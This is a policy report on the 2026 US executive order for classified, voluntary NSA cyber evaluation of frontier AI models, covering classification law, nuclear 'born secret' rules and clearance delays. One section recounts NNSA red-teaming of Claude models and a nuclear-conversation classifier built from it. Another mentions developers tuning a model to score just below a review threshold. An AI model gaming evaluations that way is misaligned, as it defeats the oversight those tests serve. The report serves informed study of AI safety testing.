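In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores but warns that developers without security clearances may not. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says that most staff at AI companies have no clearance. A result could therefore reach a company's cleared head of security but not the engineers who would have to act on it.

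### Where the 30 days could go

No official timetable is public, so the calendar below is illustrative. In it, the developer from the invented cyber test uses the review, and the NSA has already ruled that the model is covered.

| Days | What happens | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The developer sets up access to the model with its safeguards off | Security checks on the testers' computers and accounts |
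| 5–14 | Government teams run the tests | Faulty tools, or attempts that take many hours each |
| 15–17 | Officials decide which parts of the result to classify | Disagreement over paragraphs that draw on intelligence |
| 18–22 | Other agencies review the result, and officials prepare a version for the developer | Too few cleared staff at the company to receive it |
| 23–27 | The developer fixes the safeguard weakness | A fix that also blocks legitimate users |
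| 28–30 | The testers check the fix | A new weakness, with no time left to repair it |

The tests and the retest take 13 days and the fix takes five. Setting up access, classification and review take the other 12. The developer hears about the weakness at the end of day 22, with eight days left. If the testers had found the weakness on day 8 and reported it that evening, the developer would have had 22 days. SecureBio's early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra worked this way.

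Any early delay leaves less time for the fix and the retest. If the agencies needed five more days for their review, the developer would not finish its fix until day 32. It would then have to postpone the release or go ahead with an incomplete fix that nobody outside the company had checked. Because the review is voluntary, the order would not stop the developer from going ahead.

If Sacks is right that the 30 days are calendar days, they contain between 20 and 22 weekdays, about what the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for testing alone. The two sides could save time by setting up access before day 1. They could also agree in advance which findings the testers may report immediately.

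### A finished framework without a public text

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline, but the official would not describe the contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. The official explained that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. A lawsuit seeks its text.

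Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports about the companies involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico report that they wanted to continue A/B testing (comparing two versions of a system) during development without government interference. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August.

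Officials did not let those present scan or photograph the document. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the companies are essentially relying on memory. This is a poor basis for deciding who may see an unreleased model, since two companies may remember the same confidentiality clause differently. Axios' sources also said in September that the definition of a covered model was still unclear, and one summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". They said it was also unclear how a developer should approach the government and who would review the models.

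Semafor cites another Politico report that the review would cover only the top models from US developers and would exempt cheaper AI software. A voluntary review before release was unlikely to reach Chinese developers anyway, but the exemption could also leave out a small, inexpensive American model built for hacking.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has confirmed that the administration reviewed the company's Astra model. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, he said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." OpenAI had said in August that it would ask government agencies to test Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, it had placed the model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). In his reported remarks, Altman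 did not say how long the review took, whether the NSA ruled Astra a covered model, or what results OpenAI got back.

OpenAI had also held talks with the administration before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, while the agencies were still designing the framework. Altman said the company made "many changes" during those talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Officials evidently told OpenAI something it found useful or felt it had to act on, but it is not public whether they gave it test results.

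### What National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 adds

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Defense and Energy Secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing, technical support and information sharing.

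The memorandum therefore covers how well developers protect their models from theft, which section 3 leaves out. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as guarding frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries. If the NSA learns that a foreign service is trying to steal a company's weights, the memorandum supports warning that company. The memorandum also involves the Energy Department, which has nuclear expertise that a purely cyber review does not need.

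The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same model it reviews. This could help a developer, because an agency that relies on a model has a reason to help fix it quickly. But it could also make officials reluctant to recommend a delay, or more interested in learning to use the model's hacking capabilities than in limiting them.

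### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

The group's remit is wider than that of section 3. At its first meeting, it asked the president's council of science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's final report will also cover standards for advanced models. Its reported charter proposes studying whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government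 of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

Clayton has concentrated on incidents so far. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes a timely process for reporting them as a central priority of the group. Such a process would mostly deal with harm that has already happened, whereas the NSA reviews models for dangers before release. Accounts of the group's early work do not suggest that it has taken over the NSA's decision on which models are covered. The group's recommendations could still change the review, including by extending it to biology.

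### The NSA's double role and the limit to cyber

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake in the benchmark. For example, a test might end before a slow but capable model finishes its attack, and the NSA would then conclude that the model was not covered.

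The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

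This would give the government a second opinion from people who can see the classified tests. But the centres already work for the agencies that designed the review, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but much less independent of the government. The federation accepts that another assessor would take more time and money, and the time may be the bigger problem in a 30-day window. In the illustrative calendar, an extra week would use up nearly all the time for the fix and the retest. The centres could avoid this delay by checking the benchmark every few months and leaving the NSA to assess individual models.

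Because the review is limited to cyber capabilities, a model that gives excellent advice on making a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The narrow scope makes some sense because hacking is the NSA's field and CAISI's agreements already allow tests for other dangers. But those agreements are also voluntary, and a biological finding under them does not trigger the order's process for choosing trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally of gaps if the criteria are too narrow, the review is too short or major developers decline to take part.

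### Is it licensing in fact?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the legal publication Lawfare and makes his case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

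The concern extends beyond the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, claims that these events confirmed an earlier prediction of involuntary preapproval. Altman told his staff that the limited launch was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, worries that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with.

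These events happened before the agencies finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works. The pressure on Anthropic came from export controls, which section 3 did not create. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to impose mandatory licensing without authority from a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would require reviews.

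A formal licensing rule is easier to challenge in court than an informal request. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch, so it had no denial of permission to challenge. A company that expects trouble if it refuses may treat a request as an order, and the ban in section 3 does little to help it. The clearest evidence that the review is voluntary would be a developer declining it, releasing a covered model and suffering no consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

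A developer that thinks the NSA's findings could block its release has a reason to submit its model late and volunteer little to the government about the model's weaknesses.

### Would a published threshold help adversaries?

Detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology points out. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A published threshold would also show a foreign state how capable a model must be before the NSA considers it dangerous. A developer that wanted to avoid review could then tune its model to score just below the threshold.

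Semafor's columnist adds that the review's main value is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

These arguments are strongest for the test tasks and weaker for the threshold, which could be described in general terms without revealing the tasks. They hardly apply to the framework's procedures, because an attacker gains little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how long the government may keep a transcript or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

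The secrecy also disadvantages those outside the talks. In Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. A small company that was not at the August meeting may not know that its model qualifies. Hickok points out that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so Congress may not learn whether the review has found anything.

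Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes, as a compromise, that the government keep the benchmark classified but publish a rough screen based on capability or computing power, much as export controls on hardware use public measures such as processor speed. Any developer whose model met the screen's criteria would know to contact the government. A screen based on computing power would miss some small models trained specifically for hacking and include some large ones that are poor at it. Developers of those large models would face a review of at most 30 days, which they could still decline.

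## When does an evaluation result become classified?

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's cyber benchmark classified, but an equally dangerous result that a developer produces in its own laboratory may not be, because in most fields US officials can classify only information that the government has some claim to. Information about nuclear weapons is the exception, so a company's model could, in principle, generate a paragraph about them that the company has no right to publish.

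### The general rule

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rule. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, named it as the source of the government's classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the order, officials may classify information only if it meets four conditions.

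Only an official with "original classification authority" can decide to classify a new finding. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates have this authority, and they can delegate it in writing to other government officials. A CAISI tester therefore cannot classify a new finding without such a delegation, and a company executive cannot classify one at all.

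The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had someone produce it on the government's behalf. This condition excludes most of what a developer learns from testing its own model, however dangerous that information is.

The information has to concern one of eight subjects. The most relevant to AI evaluations are weapons of mass destruction, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure that matter to national security. Almost any serious cyber or CBRN finding would fit at least one, so disputes are more likely to be about who produced the finding.

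Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. In the invented cyber test, an official could say that the paragraph on blacking out a region would show a foreign military which switching stations to attack. A vague worry that hackers might find the report interesting would not be enough. The label is Confidential for ordinary damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

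An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. Officials also may not classify information to hide mistakes, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition. These limits are hard to enforce from outside government. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge a classification, but a developer whose staff have no clearances has no such access. Members of the public can ask for a declassification review, and the last appeal goes to an interagency panel. According to ISOO, the panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed its deadline. A developer would probably have withdrawn the model from sale by the time the panel ruled.

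The official who classifies a result sets a date or event when the classification ends. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which is longer than companies have been selling access to large language models. The official can instead choose a period of up to 25 years.

### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the initial decision that information needs protection. Derivative classification happens when someone later restates or summarises classified information in a new document, or follows a classification guide that lists what is secret. That person needs training but no original classification authority.

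Suppose an official has decided that a list of the attack tools used by a foreign intelligence service is Secret. If a CAISI tester builds a test from the list and describes one of the tools in the report, the tester must mark that description Secret too, and does not need to ask the official again. A classification guide can have a much wider effect. If an agency's guide classified any model's ability to take over a certain type of control system as Secret, testers would have to mark every result that showed this ability Secret, including results for models built after the official approved the guide.

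Derivative classification saves time because nobody has to decide separately how much damage each result could do. But if a classification guide is too broad, testers will keep classifying results unnecessarily until somebody revises the guide. The tester has to use the longest classification period among the sources.

The order limits how much of a report becomes classified. Agencies must mark which portions are classified, and when only a small part of a report is, they should put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable. CAISI could send the developer the body of the report on the cyber test and keep the paragraph on the regional blackout in an addendum for cleared readers.

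The order also covers contractors and grantees who produce something they think needs classification but have no authority to classify it. They must protect it and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject. The agency has 30 days to decide, which would use up the whole review period under Executive Order 14409. An outside evaluator working under a CAISI contract would have to follow this procedure. A developer that only lends CAISI a model under a voluntary memorandum is probably not a contractor for this purpose, though much depends on the terms.

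Classified test questions also restrict where a test can run. In a notice on AI, ISOO (2026) reminded agency staff that they may not enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such information. Testers therefore cannot type classified questions into the developer's ordinary service, and somebody has to install the model on an accredited system first.

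### When unclassified facts become secret together

Officials can classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the compilation reveals a connection that meets the four conditions and that the separate facts do not reveal.

Five developers might each give CAISI an unclassified score for their model's ability to break into water utilities. If an analyst put the scores in a table beside a public list of the control software that utilities use, the table might show that all five models defeat the same product, which most large American utilities depend on. An official could then classify the table. Each developer could still use and publish its own score, because only the connection between the scores and the product is secret. Deleting the column of product names might make the table unclassified again.

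If one of the developers collected the same five scores from published system cards and drew the same conclusion, the general rule would not stop it from publishing, because the government would have had no part in the work.

Compilation makes classification harder to predict. A tester may judge each of ten paragraphs unclassified and then learn that the whole report is Secret. This is another reason for testers to report findings as they arise.

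### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has its own category of secrets, called Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category, but it makes no exception for data that a private person produced.

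Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, which applies the Atomic Energy Act to AI models, explains that information is ordinarily "born in the open" and becomes secret only when the government acts. Restricted Data, however, is classified from the moment somebody creates it, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine.

The department's rules narrow the definition, which read literally would cover much of what a nuclear engineering degree teaches. The rules presume that basic science, most information about civilian power reactors, and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. The help a model gives a student with reactor physics would therefore generally be presumed unclassified.

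The rules are less clear about new discoveries by private companies. Under one provision, new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. Under another, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but need not give details. A cautious company would assume that its discovery is classified from the start, as the first provision suggests, even though the second suggests that it is not classified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides.

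The Department of Energy has required the Secretary's signature since 1998. Secrecy News (2001) reports that the department adopted the requirement after public interest groups criticised the whole idea of classifying private discoveries. The first announcement came three years later, in the *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), which concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the method since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought rights to it in 1996. The owners did not contest the decision.

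SILEX is not unique, although FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls it "the rarest of birds" in US classification policy. In a later correction, Secrecy News reported that current and former officials recalled another laser enrichment technology and laser fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process. Those researchers would at least have known what they had invented, whereas a developer whose model produces a convincing answer about weapon design may have nobody on staff who can tell whether it is right.

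### United States v. The Progressive

The best-known legal test of the doctrine began in 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February, an editor at *The Progressive* magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. The magazine refused their offer to help rewrite those passages, and the government sued on 8 March.

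The defendants argued that the information was already public. The government replied that the article contained a core of unpublished information, and that facts from public sources could become dangerous when combined. It also relied on the born-secret doctrine. According to a passage from its brief in the New York Law Journal, even Morland's original work could be Restricted Data, because Congress had meant such information to be "classified at birth".

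In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) proposed mediation and, when the parties did not agree to it, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not publicly available. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counted as disclosure.

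The courts never went beyond a preliminary injunction, which requires only a reasonable likelihood of success and lasts until a final judgment. In June, Warren held a closed hearing on the defendants' request to lift the injunction, but it remained in force. Then, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers published the secret information. The government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

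The case also leaves the born-secret doctrine largely untested. Secrecy News points out that the dispute concerned information the government had already produced and classified before Morland worked it out again, not a new invention. Warren also did not have to decide whether a synthesis of purely public facts could be Restricted Data, because he found that some of the concepts were not public. Both questions matter for AI, since a model can combine thousands of public sources and may also suggest something new. A company that wanted to publish such output would have serious First Amendment arguments, but testing them would risk an injunction and prosecution.

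### An exploit found twice

Suppose the developer in the invented cyber test finds the flaw in the remote-access program by itself, two weeks before CAISI does. At that point the government has no claim to the exploit, so no official can classify it. The developer may study the exploit, use it to improve its safeguards and report it to the program's maker. Classification law would even let the developer publish it, though a contract or export controls might not.

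The developer then sends CAISI a copy. An official could classify a CAISI report that combines the exploit with intelligence about foreign hackers. The official's power to classify the copy itself is less certain, because the order requires government "control" but does not define the word. The case for classifying the developer's original is weaker still, since sending somebody a copy does not normally give them control of what the sender already knows. A sentence in the testing contract could remove the doubt about control.

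Next, CAISI's testers find the flaw themselves. The government has now produced the information, so an official could classify CAISI's version of the exploit. The developer may keep using the version it found earlier, because the order covers only knowledge that the government owns, controls or produced. The developer would be wise to keep dated records, because without them it might struggle to prove that its warning to the program's maker came from its own tests.

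If CAISI shows its classified report to a cleared employee of the developer, the employee may not copy anything from it into the company's own file. If CAISI has found a faster way to exploit the flaw, the company may still describe its own slower method to the program's maker, but not the faster one. If CAISI's knowledge of the flaw is also classified, the company cannot mention it, so the maker may take the warning less seriously.

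The developer is in a weaker position if only CAISI found the flaw. If the developer received the logs of the joint test before an official decided to classify them, its copy contains information that the government produced, and the order has no exception for copies already shared in confidence. The agency would probably ask the developer to delete the logs or move them to an approved system, perhaps while its engineers are using them to repair the safeguards. CAISI could reduce this risk by reporting the safeguard weakness separately from the exploit, since the developer can repair its model without knowing how to break into the electricity company.

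### A biological test without the government

Suppose a developer pays university virologists to test its model, and the model corrects a mistake in a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen. The government has neither paid for the test nor helped with it. Officials cannot classify the result, because it is not the government's information, even though it concerns a weapon of mass destruction and its disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage.

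Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists told Judge Warren in 1979 that recombinant DNA might one day provide a means of destruction that should not be published, but the general rule still applies to biology. Classification rules therefore allow the developer to keep the transcript, train its filters on it, show it to another evaluator or publish it. Publishing a working procedure would still be reckless, and export controls might forbid it. The government could also ask a court for an injunction. Warren wrote that the harm in *The Progressive* would have justified one even without the Atomic Energy Act, but that was one judge's preliminary view about hydrogen bombs.

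If the developer sends the result to CAISI, officials may classify their own assessment of it. They might note, for example, that a foreign weapons programme has failed at the step the model corrected. The developer can still keep and use its transcript, but it may never learn why the result alarmed officials.

The situation is different if the government takes part from the start. If a defence agency pays the virologists, they are producing the result for the government, and an official could classify it. The developer might then no longer be able to use its own copy freely. If CAISI supplies questions based on secret intelligence, the questions are classified, and so is any transcript that reveals them. A developer that wants to be sure of keeping its results therefore has a reason to run its own test first and involve the government later, even though the government may know better what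 to test for.

### A model answer that may contain nuclear secrets

In the third case, a developer's staff ask a model how part of a nuclear weapon works, and it gives a confident, detailed three-page answer. The staff cannot tell whether the answer is correct. The Energy Department's rules apply to anyone, including a company, who generates material that may contain Restricted Data. Until a qualified person has reviewed the answer, the developer must protect it at the highest classification level it might need.

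An ordinary AI company will find this difficult because its systems may already have copied the answer to logs and backups. It should at least stop making copies and restrict access to existing ones. It should also ask the department how to submit the answer, since ordinary email would spread it further. It must not publish the answer before the department has reviewed it, and it should not send it to an outside evaluator for a second opinion. It can still reduce the danger immediately by having the model refuse detailed questions about weapon design, since this doesn't require using the answer.

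If the review finds nothing that needs protection, the developer may use the answer as it likes. If the answer matches existing secrets, it is Restricted Data, even if the model worked everything out from public sources. The developer could then keep it only under the rules for classified material, and only cleared people could read it. If the answer contains something new, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide, and the rules set no deadline. When an agency refers an unclear case, the Director of the Office of Classification has 30 days to check the existing guidance and 90 days to rule on new information. The material must be treated as at least Secret in the meantime.

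Grading the answers creates another problem, because plausible physics is much more useful to a weapon-maker once an expert has confirmed which parts are right. For this reason, the rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or correcting suspected secrets that appear in public. The score sheet for a nuclear weapons evaluation could therefore need more protection than the answers themselves.

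Whether the model itself is classified is a harder question. The rules define classified matter as anything, in physical or electronic form, that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a model can reliably reproduce a nuclear secret, its weights could fit that definition, and the developer would have trouble storing the model and even more trouble selling it. It is unclear whether the department would read the definition this way. It could instead ask the developer to train the model not to reveal the secret.

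### From classified tests to a filter for Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the work as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. The pilot started with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. The testing took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one. NNSA's staff could therefore draw on classified knowledge without revealing it to the company.

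This kept the secrets safe but did little to protect the model's users. Anthropic could not have used a verdict alone to decide what to block, and it could not have used the full transcripts and the experts' comments in a commercial product.

According to Anthropic, the two sides got round this with a list of indicators that NNSA wrote after a year of red-teaming. The indicators distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote them at a classification level that allowed it to share them with Anthropic's team. The company used them to build a classifier, a machine-learning program that reads nuclear conversations with Claude and flags those that look dangerous.

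Anthropic and NNSA also needed a way to test the classifier. NNSA could not release its classified material, and Anthropic did not want to give the agency its customers' conversations. So NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of invented ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 of these invented prompts. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

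In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the rollout in August 2025, 16 months after the red-teaming began.

Together, the three figures show what share of the test prompts was harmful. Because there were no false alarms, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all have been for harmful prompts that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the set must have been harmful. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even if those 80 were typical of real conversations, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still have labeled them all correctly.

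In real use, harmless conversations are far more common. Suppose that 10,000 people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude and ten of them want a weapon. A classifier with the same detection rate would catch nine or ten of them. But if it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, or about 100 people, more than nine in ten of its alerts would be wrong.

The classifier produced false alarms after Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, in which a system summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic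 but gives no error rates for that traffic.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, there is nothing for a classifier to protect. She underestimates what a model might infer from public sources. Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. A classifier can also alert the company to someone trying to build a weapon, even if the model's answers are useless to them. But Khlaaf is right that the public evidence does not establish how much danger there was. Anthropic's account omits the red-teaming results, including whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer.

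### Would this work for biology or hacking?

The project successfully built a classified judgement into a commercial product. NNSA's experts, who knew which questions mattered and why, gave the company signs to look for but withheld the reasons. They then checked the company's work by marking examples that contained no secrets. This allowed the agency to keep its findings classified without the company having to put its whole safeguards team through clearance.

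This was easier for nuclear weapons because NNSA has the experts and belongs to the department that decides which nuclear information is secret. NNSA could therefore write the list at a suitable level without long negotiations with other agencies. Expertise in biological weapons is spread across health, defence and other agencies, and much of the dangerous biological knowledge is in published papers, which no agency controls.

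A question about designing a warhead looks different from one about reactor safety or cancer treatment, but in biology, a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question about the same virus. In cybersecurity, a company's defenders may ask for an exploit to test their own network in exactly the words an intruder would use. A list of suspicious topics would not separate legitimate users from malicious ones, so the developer would have to know more about the user, such as whether they work for the network's owner.

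Attackers' tools also change much faster than the physics of nuclear weapons, which changes so slowly that indicators based on a year of testing were still useful when the classifier was ready. If an agency took 16 months to turn secret intelligence about hackers into a filter, the hackers would probably be using different tools by then.

The classifier also depends on the developer running the model on its own systems, so it cannot protect an open-weight model.

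## Who at a company may be told a classified result?

NNSA wrote its nuclear indicators at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read them. An agency that cannot do this has to find someone at the company who may lawfully receive the result at its existing classification level, and few people at an AI company are likely to qualify.

### What the person and the company need

Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if they hold a personnel clearance at the right level, have signed a government nondisclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. An accountant at the developer could not read the test report just because they had a clearance. The order also requires that the person need the information to perform or assist in a government function. Making a commercial product safer might not obviously count, so an agency would be wise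 to state in its testing agreement that the work includes repairing the model.

Under the federal industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117, the company must also have a facility clearance from the government before it or its employees can receive classified information. This requirement, set out in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, applies even if the company never keeps a classified document. A company that does keep classified documents also needs approved storage, and an authorised computer system if it works on them electronically.

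A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and can do so only once the company needs classified information to take part in a contract or other agreement. A developer therefore cannot get a clearance in advance in case a future test produces a classified result. The words "or other agreement" might let an agency sponsor a developer based on a voluntary testing agreement, but the agency would still have to show a real government need. MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026), a study of security rules in the defence industry, lists the lack of sponsors as a barrier to new companies.

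The company must also be organised under US law and located in the United States, which rules out an evaluator that exists only in London. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. If a cleared company appoints a new senior manager, its board can exclude that person from classified information while the clearance is pending. The head of the company might then have to decide whether to release a model without hearing why an agency is worried about the release.

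### Foreign owners and nuclear secrets

Before granting a facility clearance, the government reviews whether foreign owners, lenders or business partners could influence the company, which must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form. In ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), an industry representative complained that the form's question about agreements with foreign persons is so broad that companies spend months collecting details of irrelevant commercial arrangements. A developer that sells access to its model around the world could have a very large number of agreements to list.

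Foreign money does not automatically disqualify a company. The government can accept safeguards, such as approved outside directors or a plan that keeps a foreign parent away from classified work. But officials may find a start-up's ownership hard to assess, so MITRE recommends training them in venture capital, seed investors and the tables that show who owns which shares.

Some foreign-owned companies also need a second approval before they can see the most closely held information: Restricted Data, secret communications equipment, and intelligence that reveals sources or methods. The agency that controls the information must agree, and ISOO acknowledges that the company has to wait for that agreement.

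The Energy Department issues its own clearances for nuclear information, called Q and L, with Q covering the more sensitive secrets. *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (Department of Energy, 2016) describes how the department decides who receives them. A security officer whom the Defense Department has cleared for a Secret cyber finding may therefore be unable to attend an Energy Department briefing on a nuclear finding.

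### How long the approvals take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most clearances for company employees. According to the trade site ClearanceJobs, the agency's latest averages are 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance. More than half of that time comes after the investigation, when officials take 126 days to decide a Top Secret case and 117 days to decide a Secret one.

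DCSA has published target times for facility clearances, but these are not much of a guide to how long companies wait now. ISOO's minutes give an official average time for authorising classified computer systems and an industry estimate of the time it takes to accredit secure facilities.

| What the company or employee needs | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First Top Secret clearance | 243 days | Average for company employees |
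| First Secret clearance | 197 days | Average for company employees |
| Facility clearance and foreign-ownership review | 14 days for 90% of cases, 30 days for the rest | Official target |
| Measures to limit foreign influence | 45 days | Official target for the average |
| Authorised classified computer system | 64 days | Official average |
| Accredited secure facility | 12 to 18 months | Industry estimate |

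A company can nominate employees for clearances while its own is pending, although nobody gets access until both decisions are favourable. Even so, if a developer nominated an uncleared engineer for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, an average case would take 243 days and end seven months after the review did. At the recent pace, the lead among frontier models would change about five times in those 243 days.

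Other official figures are lower because they cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 40 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) put Secret clearances at 156 days, also without the slowest tenth, so the rise to 197 does not mean the wait grew by 41 days.

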